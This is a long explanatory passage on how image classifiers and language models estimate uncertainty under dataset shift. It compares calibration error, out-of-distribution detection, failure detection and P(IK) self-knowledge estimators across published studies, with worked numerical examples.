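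The newer models were more accurate on ImageNet but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. If all of that calibration error came from underconfidence, its mean confidence was about 77%. On ImageNetV2, the ECE of the newer models fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of the older models rose by between 0.016 and 0.051. On artificially corrupted images, the newer models' ECE also fell as their accuracy got worse.

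A single effect could explain both changes. Suppose models A and B are both right on 85% of ordinary pictures. A's mean confidence is 88%, so its signed gap is +3 points, and B's is 76%, so its gap is −9. On unfamiliar pictures, both models' accuracy falls by 15 points but their mean confidence falls by only 10. Both gaps therefore rise by 5 points, to +8 for A and −4 for B. If each model errs in the same direction at every level of confidence, A's ECE rises from 0.03 to 0.08 and B's falls from 0.09 to 0.04.

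The table also shows the gaps for larger shifts. The last column is for a version of B after an engineer has raised its confidence by 9 points to correct it on ordinary pictures.

| Push towards overconfidence | Model A | Model B | Model B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary pictures) | +3 | −9 | 0 |
| 5 points | +8 | −4 | +5 |
| 10 points | +13 | +1 | +10 |
| 20 points | +23 | +11 | +20 |

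B's confidence responds no more to the shift than A's does. B only starts further from overconfidence, and once the shift moves it more than 18 points in that direction, its calibration is worse than on ordinary pictures.

The ImageNetV2 results are consistent with this explanation. If the newer models were underconfident throughout and the older ones overconfident throughout, the shift raised the newer models' gaps by 2.2 to 3.7 points and the older models' by 1.6 to 5.1. These ranges overlap, so the newer models' confidence may have adjusted to the new photographs no better than some older models' did.

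Minderer and colleagues had described the same effect in 2021. One of the model families they tested, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident on ordinary photographs, and its ECE improved under corruption. After they applied a temperature fitted on ordinary photographs, its ECE rose with corruption, as in every other family. They argue that such a model is biased towards a particular level of shift rather than better calibrated in general. Because its confidence on ordinary photographs is too low, a system using a 90% rule would send people many cases that it could have handled itself.

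### When correcting underconfidence does harm

An engineer who tests model B only on ordinary pictures would probably correct its underconfidence with a temperature below 1. The correction helps on ordinary pictures, but the table shows that it can do harm on unfamiliar ones. If the shift pushes the gap up by $s$ points, the size of the gap is $|s-9|$ without the correction and $s$ with it. The correction therefore helps if $s$ is below 4.5 and does harm if $s$ is above 4.5. (Real temperature scaling changes some confidences more than others, so the turning point would not be exactly half the original gap.)

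Hekler and colleagues found that correction methods fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs raised EVA's ECE, compared with no correction, at corruption intensities 4 and 5 and on ImageNetV2, which is a fairly mild shift. The methods helped ResNet and ViT more consistently, as expected for overconfident models, and hardly changed Swin.

However, underconfidence probably explains only part of the newer models' good results. Correction removed much of the advantage that underconfidence gave them, yet their ECE under severe shifts was still lower than the older models', so something else must also have kept their confidence closer to their accuracy. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with a simple correction such as temperature scaling, although that correction may need checking if severe shifts are likely.

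### Medical pictures and street scenes

The improvement under shift disappeared when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned models for medical tasks, using breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, retinal scans and photographs of skin lesions. They also corrupted the skin photographs in 15 ways. ECE rose with the error rate in every architecture they tested, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE under corruption, and BEiT's ECE rose the least.

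A new architecture alone therefore does not make calibration improve under shift. Hekler and colleagues think the ImageNet results depended on extensive pre-training with similar pictures. Fine-tuning may also have removed the underconfidence that let the ECE fall. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, and it tested corruption on only one of the four medical datasets.

Results for segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, are also evidence against a general improvement in calibration. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) tested models trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Under shift, recent transformers and ConvNeXt kept much more of their accuracy than older ResNet models, but ECE rose sharply for all the models.

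### Eight tasks with realistic shifts

Artificial corruptions may not represent the changes in data that occur when models are used. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, by Mélanie Roschewitz and colleagues, tests models on eight tasks with more realistic changes, including tissue samples from new hospitals, mammograms from different scanners, retinal photographs from other countries, and wildlife pictures from new locations. The hardest change for ordinary pictures was having models trained on photographs classify paintings, sketches and clip art.

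The researchers trained 420 models, some from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on broad collections of data. They combined five training methods with ten methods for correcting confidence after training.

Fine-tuned foundation models were consistently better calibrated on the shifted data than models trained from random weights, whichever correction the researchers used. This held even when the models trained from random weights had one of the best corrections for shifted data. The advantage was clearest in the Brier score, which also reflects accuracy, but it appeared in ECE too.

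For single models, the most effective correction was to add unrelated pictures to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, about 10% as many as the ordinary calibration pictures. Since none of the model's classes is correct for a texture, they set the target to equal probability for every class. They then fitted a temperature to the combined set as usual.

This lowers confidence on familiar pictures too. Suppose a two-class model is right on 88% of familiar pictures and gives every picture, including the textures, a confidence of 88%. With 1,000 familiar pictures and 100 textures, the best single confidence is

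$$\frac{1000 \times 0.88 + 100 \times 0.50}{1100} = 84.5\%.$$

The model is now underconfident by 3.5 points on familiar images, so, as with model B, its accuracy can fall somewhat under shift before it becomes overconfident. This may explain why the textures helped even when they did not resemble the task, as with medical images.

Ordinary temperature scaling with textures added to the calibration set did at least as well as a more complicated method that calculates a separate temperature for each image. With textures included, the differences between correction methods were not statistically significant. For fine-tuned foundation models, temperature scaling with textures gave the best calibration, averaged over familiar and shifted data, on six of the eight tasks.

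Training methods that discourage high confidence had a similar effect. Roschewitz and colleagues combined label smoothing with entropy regularisation, which rewards a model for spreading its probability across classes. Without correction after training, models trained this way from random weights had the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks. In two of the tasks, their ECE was half that of ordinary training. With correction after training, no method was consistently better than ordinary training.

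Improving calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data. For models trained from random weights, this trade-off appeared in five of the eight tasks. Lehmann and colleagues found a larger trade-off on satellite and aerial pictures. They replaced the usual final layer with a Gaussian process, which is typically less certain about inputs unlike its training examples. This roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures.

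Ensembles of three models were better calibrated on shifted data than their members. Adding textures to the calibration set often worsened the ensembles' calibration on both familiar and shifted data, probably because averaging already lowers confidence and the textures lower it too far. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best results from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging.

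### CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match pictures with captions from the web. It can do zero-shot classification, which means classifying a picture without training on the classes, by comparing the picture with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the best match.

Early findings about CLIP's calibration disagreed. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its level of accuracy, but *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) found it generally miscalibrated without correction. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot versions of CLIP, 44 fine-tuned ones and 127 other ImageNet models, and its results suggest that much of the difference comes from the training data. The earlier favourable results came mainly from versions trained on OpenAI's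 own collection of pictures and captions. Versions trained on 80 million pairs from LAION, a public collection, were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet models.

Temperature scaling works unusually well on zero-shot CLIP. A temperature fitted on ordinary ImageNet photographs also improved CLIP's calibration on the unfamiliar sets. CLIP was the only model whose calibration error fell on ImageNet-A. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in 35 models trained on images and text. Temperature scaling reduced their average ECE to 0.05, while that of ordinary ImageNet models rose to 0.15.

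A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, substantially reduced these models' ECE on the drawings and sculptures of ImageNet-R, even though the classes differ. About 40 to 50 labelled pictures were enough to fit it. This suggests that the models' miscalibration is similar across datasets, so one correction works for many datasets. BERT and RoBERTa, by contrast, needed very different temperatures on different datasets.

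"Out of distribution" has a weaker meaning for zero-shot CLIP than for a classifier trained on ImageNet. Drawings differ from the photographs in the ImageNet classifier's training data, but CLIP was trained on a broad collection of web images that probably included many drawings. For CLIP, the drawings are out of distribution only relative to the photographs used to fit the temperature.

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised both its accuracy and its calibration error on every test set that Tu, Deng and Gedeon used. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) tracked these changes during training. Accuracy improved quickly at first, while the outputs stayed close to the original model's. Later training changed confidence more than it improved classification, and calibration got worse.

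Calibration also depends on the fine-tuning method. Temperature scaling restored good calibration after WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, but not after FLYP, which continues to train the model to match images with text. These results are compatible with those of Roschewitz and colleagues, because fine-tuning can worsen CLIP's calibration and still leave it better calibrated than a model trained from random weights.

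### Pre-training, architecture and training recipe

The clearest evidence that pre-training helps calibration comes from Roschewitz and colleagues, who trained one ViT from random weights and fine-tuned another from the foundation model DINOv2. The pre-trained model was better calibrated, and the two had the same size and architecture, so neither can explain the difference. Among models trained from random weights, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. The larger models that did well under corruption in Minderer and colleagues' study mostly had extensive pre-training, which may explain the different result.

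More pre-training data does not always improve calibration. Minderer and colleagues pre-trained versions of BiT, a family of large ResNets, on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECE of a small BiT model was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. But they measured this on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so more data could still help on unfamiliar ones.

The type of pre-training also matters, as results on cloudy satellite images show. Lehmann and colleagues found that corruption changed internal representations less in models pre-trained on satellite and aerial images, but these representations lost just as much of the information needed for the task. If a representation hardly changes, the classifier's confidence could stay high even when the evidence for its answer is gone.

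The evidence about architecture is harder to interpret. Minderer and colleagues found that ViT was better calibrated than BiT at any given accuracy, and that neither model size nor the amount of pre-training fully explained the difference. They suggested that networks without convolutions might have an advantage. Hekler and colleagues' results count against a simple version of this idea, because ConvNeXt is convolutional and did better under shift than their ViT. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) compared 523 classifiers on familiar ImageNet pictures and found that only a subset of ViTs gave the best uncertainty estimates. One of them was 99% accurate on the 47% of pictures where it was most confident. Other ViTs did less well, so training probably matters as well as architecture.

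The training recipe can determine whether a model starts out overconfident or underconfident. Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how corrupted the images were. After scaling on ordinary photographs, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every corruption intensity. In this experiment, label smoothing only changed how overconfident or underconfident the network was before scaling. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, whose calibration seemed to improve under corruption, was the only family in their study trained with label smoothing.

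The same may be true of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, but Hekler and colleagues used published models that differ in architecture, pre-training and training recipe. Their ViT had also been pre-trained on about the same labelled images as ConvNeXt, so those images alone cannot explain why only ConvNeXt's calibration improved. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train each architecture with each recipe and each pre-training dataset, then compare the results before and after temperature scaling. They would also have to check that the pre-training datasets contained few images like those in the unfamiliar test sets.

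## Out-of-distribution detection as a test of uncertainty

When inputs belong to none of a model's classes, such as images of house numbers given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, researchers often test uncertainty through out-of-distribution (OOD) detection instead of calibration. They mix in-distribution and OOD inputs, rank them all by the model's uncertainty, and report the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random OOD input ranks as more uncertain than a random in-distribution one.

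Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) set out the out-of-distribution detection test in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term. They used a classifier's highest softmax probability to tell correct from incorrect answers on familiar pictures, and to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.93 for the first task and 0.95 for the second when the unfamiliar pictures were photographs of scenes such as rooms and landscapes.

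Many later papers also report a false positive rate. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then measure the share of out-of-distribution inputs it also accepts. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which slightly alters each image and applies temperature scaling before taking the highest probability. In one comparison, ODIN cut the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%.

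### Four common scores

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and foxes sees four pictures, with these invented raw scores:

| Picture | Raw scores (cat, dog, fox) | Highest probability | Entropy | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat (familiar) | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 0.02 | 8.0 |
| A cat beside a dog (familiar) | 6, 5.5, 1 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 6.5 |
| An airplane (foreign) | 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 3.1 |
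| A house number (foreign) | 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.49 | 1.04 | 1.7 |

A detector treats a picture as foreign if its highest probability is low or its entropy is high. The energy score is $\log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$, where $z_k$ is the raw score of class $k$, and a low value suggests a foreign picture. (Some papers reverse its sign.)

Of the four pairs of one familiar and one foreign picture, the highest probability orders three correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. It misorders the pair made up of the airplane and the cat beside a dog, because the classifier splits its probability between cat and dog for the familiar picture but gives the airplane a high probability of being a cat. Entropy misorders the same pair. The energy score orders all four pairs correctly because it uses the overall level of the raw scores, which is low for the airplane. Softmax discards that level because it depends only on the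 differences between raw scores. Real networks do not always give foreign pictures lower raw scores, so energy is not always the better choice.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features instead of its outputs. If $f(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$, $\mu_c$ is the average list for training examples of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary within classes, the squared distance to the nearest class is

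$$\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

If the features vary independently, a feature that is 2 units from the class average adds 16 to the squared Mahalanobis distance when its standard deviation is 0.5, but only 0.25 when its standard deviation is 4. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein describe methods based on this distance as among the most effective for ImageNet-scale detection, but say their results vary greatly between models. Rescaling every feature vector to the same length reduces this variation.

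### Why researchers use this test

A model with good uncertainty estimates should be less confident on inputs unlike anything in its training data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) therefore uses OOD detection as well as accuracy and ECE to evaluate models designed to "know when they do not know".

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) argue in *Trust Issues* that a hospital model trained before COVID-19 should be less certain about patients with the disease, so that it does not mislead doctors. They tested single networks, ensembles and Bayesian networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. In one experiment, they removed groups such as newborns, epilepsy patients or planned admissions from the training data, then checked whether the models were less certain about them. The models were noticeably less certain only about newborns, whose measurements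 differed most from other patients'.

In another experiment, they multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by a factor of 10 to 10,000. As the factor grew, the AUROC for distinguishing corrupted records from ordinary ones fell well below 0.5 for most models, so those models were usually more certain about the corrupted records. Hein and colleagues' theorem predicts this behaviour for very large inputs.

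The corruption result shows a clear fault, because a wildly wrong measurement should not make a prediction more certain. The results for patient groups are harder to interpret. If a model predicts deaths as accurately for epilepsy patients as for everyone else, there is no reason for its confidence to be lower for them.

### Good detection with bad calibration, and the reverse

Three invented models show how far the two properties can diverge. Each gives the same confidence to every input from the same source.

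| Model | Confidence and accuracy on familiar inputs | Confidence and accuracy on new inputs | AUROC, familiar against new | Signed gap on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99%, 99% | 98%, 0% | 1.0 | +98 points |
| B | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 90%, 90% | 60%, 90% | 1.0 | −30 points |

Model A is tested on new inputs that belong to none of its classes. It detects them perfectly, but a system using the 90% rule would still accept all of its wrong answers. Models B and C are tested on blurred pictures, which they classify as accurately as sharp ones. B is rightly confident in its answers, yet its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. C gets a perfect AUROC because it has low confidence in its answers on blurred pictures, even though they are usually correct.

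In Hendrycks and Gimpel's results, two classifiers detected out-of-distribution inputs about equally well but differed widely in their confidence on those inputs. Their CIFAR-100 classifier separated CIFAR-100 images from scenes with an AUROC of 0.91, and its mean confidence on the scenes was 56%. Their MNIST classifier separated digits from random noise with an AUROC of 0.90, but its mean confidence on the noise was 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that softmax probabilities can mislead when read directly as confidence.

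They also trained a classifier to judge whether film reviews were positive, and used product reviews as the out-of-distribution data. The AUROC was 0.95, and mean confidence on the product reviews was 62%. But product reviews can also be positive or negative. If the classifier judged 80% of them correctly, it was underconfident by 18 points, and if it judged 50% correctly, it was overconfident by 12. The AUROC would be the same in both cases.

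### Uncertainty about the label and about the origin

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment to these scores can make them reliable detectors. A classifier's probabilities describe uncertainty about which of its labels applies, not about whether the input comes from the training distribution. The image of a cat beside a dog is hard to label even though it resembles the training data, while the airplane gets a confident label even though it does not.

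Classifiers trained on ImageNet can be uncertain about familiar images and certain about foreign ones. Many ImageNet images show objects from several of its classes, which makes a single label uncertain. When uncertainty was used to separate these images from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from other classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as certain about images of striped textures as about familiar images, so detection of the textures was close to chance. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones on average.

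Features can fail too, because training does not require a network to learn distinctions it doesn't need to separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to 95% accuracy on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. Fur and legs may be enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs have both. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for distinguishing dogs from the training classes.

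To find out how much of the problem lies in the features and how much in the score, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on features from both familiar and foreign pictures. An ordinary detector never has both. They tested the oracle with four ImageNet-trained networks and three foreign datasets. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

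The features also contained useful information that the Mahalanobis distance did not use. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But choosing them required access to the foreign pictures, and the best choice for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A developer who does not know what kind of foreign input will arrive cannot make this choice in advance.

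One test by Li and colleagues shows why poor out-of-distribution detection need not mean poor uncertainty estimates. They trained BART, a language model, on MNLI and treated SNLI as out-of-distribution. A threshold on BART's uncertainty scores that accepted 95% of MNLI examples also accepted over 95% of SNLI examples. Li and colleagues count this as a failure. But SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI, so BART may have been confident because it could label the SNLI examples correctly.

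### Ensembles, outliers and larger models

Li and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies, including ensembles and Bayesian methods, which measure how much plausible models disagree. With more in-distribution training data, fewer models remain plausible and they disagree less, even though out-of-distribution inputs are as unlike the training data as before. In a small experiment with a Bayesian last layer, detection got worse as the training set grew.

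This argument does not apply to every kind of foreign input. Training on more ordinary MNIST digits would never reduce Bayesian uncertainty about the weights for the corner pixels, which are always black, so a picture with bright corners would still cause disagreement. Li and colleagues fixed the features in their experiment and let only a linear layer vary, which leaves less room for this kind of disagreement.

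Outlier exposure trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class on unrelated pictures. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this improved detection on most datasets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on pictures with covariate shift. Roschewitz and colleagues used unrelated textures only to fit a temperature, which leaves accuracy unchanged because it does not change the predicted class.

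Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then detected bottles and cans as "anything else", which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Larger models with more pre-training are generally better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but progress is slow on difficult cases. With features from the largest version of DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC for distinguishing ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was still below 0.95, and the best practical method scored lower.

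A generative model, which estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution, might seem better suited to the task. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is foreign depends on

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{foreign})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})},$$

and the generative model estimates only the denominator. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers that follow a normal distribution centred on 0, and foreign ones follow a normal distribution centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model that fits the familiar numbers perfectly treats −2 and +2 as equally suspicious, although +2 is far more likely to be foreign. Its AUROC for familiar against foreign numbers is 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, treats larger numbers as more suspicious and gets 0.92. The best detector depends on what the foreign inputs are, which the familiar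 data do not reveal.

### What defenders of detection can reply

An unreliable detector can still be useful. If it accepts 95% of familiar pictures and 60% of foreign ones, it rejects 40% of the foreign pictures but only 5% of the familiar ones. Many systems would benefit from that. Li and colleagues acknowledge that extensive pre-training over many classes usually improves the result.

Some poor results also come from flawed benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes one whose supposedly out-of-distribution set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC for separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper covers different tests from those Li and colleagues studied and presents its findings as complementary to theirs.

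A stronger reply is that under semantic shift, where inputs belong to classes the model was not trained on, every answer is wrong, so detecting such an input also detects an error. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) accept this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, although they oppose using detection as a general test of safety.

Safety engineers also have a reason to detect unfamiliar inputs that the model might classify correctly. Suppose they have tested a landing system only in clear weather. In fog, they know neither its error rate nor whether its confidence is reliable, so a warning that conditions have changed is useful even if the system turns out to work there.

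Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, build this into a design for systems that find runways in camera images. One monitor checks whether the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, another looks for images unlike the training data, and a third looks for signs of model error. They classify an unfamiliar image as a threat rather than a failure because the model may still handle it correctly. European aviation guidance also recognises the need to monitor for OOD data.

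These replies justify detecting unfamiliar inputs, but they do not make detection a good way to evaluate a classifier's confidence. An engineer who wants to know whether there is fog can use a separate detector or a weather report, and use the classifier's confidence to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

### Scoring errors instead of origin

Another reason to prefer calibration, according to Desai and Durrett, is that detection "assumes a discrete notion of domain". Many changes in data are gradual, with no obvious point at which the data become out-of-distribution. For example, when Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. A researcher can test calibration on these images by checking whether confidence falls to match accuracy, without having to decide which brightness levels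 count as out-of-distribution, as a detection test requires.

If the pictures at factor 2 count as out-of-distribution, even a perfect OOD detector gives poor results. Given 10,000 original pictures and 10,000 brightened ones, it would reject all the brightened pictures, including 8,040 that the classifier gets right, and accept all the originals, including 630 that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend scoring a monitor on whether it rejects wrong answers. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) calls OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined" and notes that earlier researchers tried to detect new classes, while more recent ones argue for detecting failures.

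Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, compared the two aims directly. They trained BERT on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking out words from a passage. It correctly answered 81% of new SQuAD questions, 40% to 48% of questions in four other datasets, and 18% in a fifth. They then tested it on equal numbers of SQuAD questions and questions from one other dataset. The system could decline to answer, and they measured how many questions it could answer while staying at least 80% or 90% accurate.

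Besides using BERT's own confidence, they trained a small model to predict whether each answer was right. Its inputs were the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Its training examples came from SQuAD and a second dataset that was not used in the test. They also trained an outlier detector, with the same kind of model, inputs and examples, to predict whether each question came from SQuAD.

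| Method for deciding when to answer | Questions answered at 80% accuracy | Questions answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| BERT's own confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor, trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of right above wrong answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

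The outlier detector and the best error predictor differ only in what they learned to predict, but with the error predictor the system could answer almost 50% more questions at 80% accuracy. About a third of the questions it answered came from the unfamiliar dataset, and BERT got 60% of those right. A system that rejected all unfamiliar questions would lose these correct answers.

The experiment also shows how miscalibration can spoil a ranking of answers by confidence. When BERT's confidence was 0.6, its answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other datasets. A single threshold treats these answers alike, so the system answers too many unfamiliar questions and too few familiar ones. On SQuAD alone or unfamiliar data alone, the error predictor had almost no advantage over BERT's own confidence, so testing on each separately would not have revealed the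 problem.

Predicting errors in this way does not reliably identify questions that have no correct answer. Kamath and colleagues also tested their error predictor on a version of SQuAD in which some passages do not contain the answer. It scored 54.0% at identifying these questions, compared with 48.9% for always giving the most common response. Unanswerable questions look much like ordinary ones, so a system needs other training to recognise them.

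### A benchmark for detecting failures

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, extended this approach to image classifiers. Their main measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. Unlike the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers, AURC also reflects the classifier's accuracy. A classifier can raise that AUROC by making extra mistakes that are easy to spot, but these mistakes do not improve its AURC.

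The table compares two scores for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, with AURC as a percentage. The rows contain different mixtures of inputs, so the results can only be compared within a row. For the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out images from familiar classes that the classifier got wrong.

| Test pictures | Highest probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
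| Familiar | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| New varieties of the trained classes | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The Mahalanobis distance did better on two of the three sets with new classes and worse everywhere else. On new varieties of trained classes, its average error rate was more than twice as high. Across all the datasets, no method designed for OOD detection consistently beat the highest softmax probability, either from a single prediction or averaged over predictions with dropout. These methods did best mainly when the new classes were very different from the trained ones.

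Rounding may have made the highest probability look like a worse measure of uncertainty than it is in some earlier comparisons. Computers often store probabilities with 32-bit precision, which rounds many values very close to 1 to exactly 1, so they can't be ranked against each other. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit precision raised the AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers from 0.86 to 0.95.

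*A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) finds that detectors struggle to distinguish out-of-distribution images from misclassified in-distribution images, and calls this an overlooked limitation. The confusion does no harm if an operator wants to catch errors, since a person should check both kinds of image.

Failure detection does not replace calibration either, because it depends only on the order of the scores. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found little or no correlation between ECE and the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), the correction that reduced ECE most also lowered that AUROC in most cases.

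### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what someone will do with the uncertainty estimate.

| What the user needs to know | Test data | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| How often answers with a given confidence are right | Shifted inputs with a correct answer available | ECE and signed gap, with the Brier score |
| Which answers a person should check | A realistic mix of familiar and shifted inputs | AURC, or the share answered at a required accuracy |
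| Whether an input belongs to none of the classes | Familiar inputs mixed with new classes | AUROC or false positive rate for familiar against foreign, with mean confidence on the foreign inputs |
| Whether the source of the data has changed | Inputs from the old and new sources | AUROC for old against new, using a detector built for the purpose |

A hospital that uses the 90% rule needs the first two tests if its patients or scanners change, because the classifier can still be right. It needs the third if patients may have diseases that are not among the model's answers. Staff can use the fourth as a warning to collect new labels, but a high AUROC on that test would not show whether 90% confidence still means 90% accuracy.

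## Language models trained to predict whether they know an answer

Researchers can train a language model to estimate how likely it is to answer a question correctly. They may train it to do this on one kind of question, such as trivia, and then apply it to another, such as arithmetic. Here, "out of distribution" means unlike the questions used for this training, so arithmetic would count even if the model's original training data included plenty of it.

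In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained four of Anthropic's models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, to estimate the probability that they know the answer to a question. They called this estimate P(IK), for "probability that I know". It applies to a question rather than a particular answer, so a system can use it before the model has written anything.

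### Learning from trivia

To find out what a model knew, the researchers had it answer each question 30 times, with random sampling so that the answers could differ. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The total penalty for that question is

$$-20\log p - 10\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 20/30$. The estimator therefore learns to predict the share of sampled answers that are correct.

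The model had an extra output that turned its internal state at the end of the question into a probability that it knew the answer. Training adjusted both this output and the rest of the model. All the training questions came from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions.

On new TriviaQA questions, the larger models' estimates were very well calibrated. The researchers then tested the estimators on four other tasks: arithmetic, supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA), writing Python functions, and solving school math word problems (GSM8K). They also trained a second estimator on all of these tasks except GSM8K.

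The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model. A question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right, and AUROC measures how well the model's predictions separate known from unknown questions.

| Tested on | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
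| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained estimator ranked questions better than chance on every task, and larger models generally did this better. But its calibration was often poor, and it was mostly underconfident. On arithmetic, for example, it separated known from unknown problems even better than it did on trivia, but its Brier score was more than four times what training on arithmetic later achieved.

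On LAMBADA, ranking and calibration both failed. The estimator gave low probabilities to nearly all the passages, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would get. If it had given every passage 20%, for example, that score would mean the model knew the answer for roughly 65% of them, a signed gap of −45 points. Poor calibration on unfamiliar data can therefore come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

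On GSM8K, which was out of distribution for both estimators, more varied training improved calibration but changed the error from mostly underconfidence to overconfidence. Training on simple sums may have raised P(IK) for anything that looked like arithmetic, including GSM8K's multi-step problems, which the model usually failed. The improvement in the Brier score is hard to interpret, because an estimator can score well on GSM8K just by giving every problem a low probability.

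### How ranking can survive when calibration does not

Suppose a model's internal state contains a sign that is present for 80% of the questions the model knows and 20% of those it doesn't. An estimator trained on equal numbers of known and unknown questions learns to give 80% confidence when the sign is present and 20% when it is absent. The table shows the estimator's results on new sets of questions where the sign appears at the same rates for known and unknown questions.

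| Share of questions known | Accuracy with the sign (confidence 80%) | Accuracy without it (confidence 20%) | AUROC, known against unknown | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
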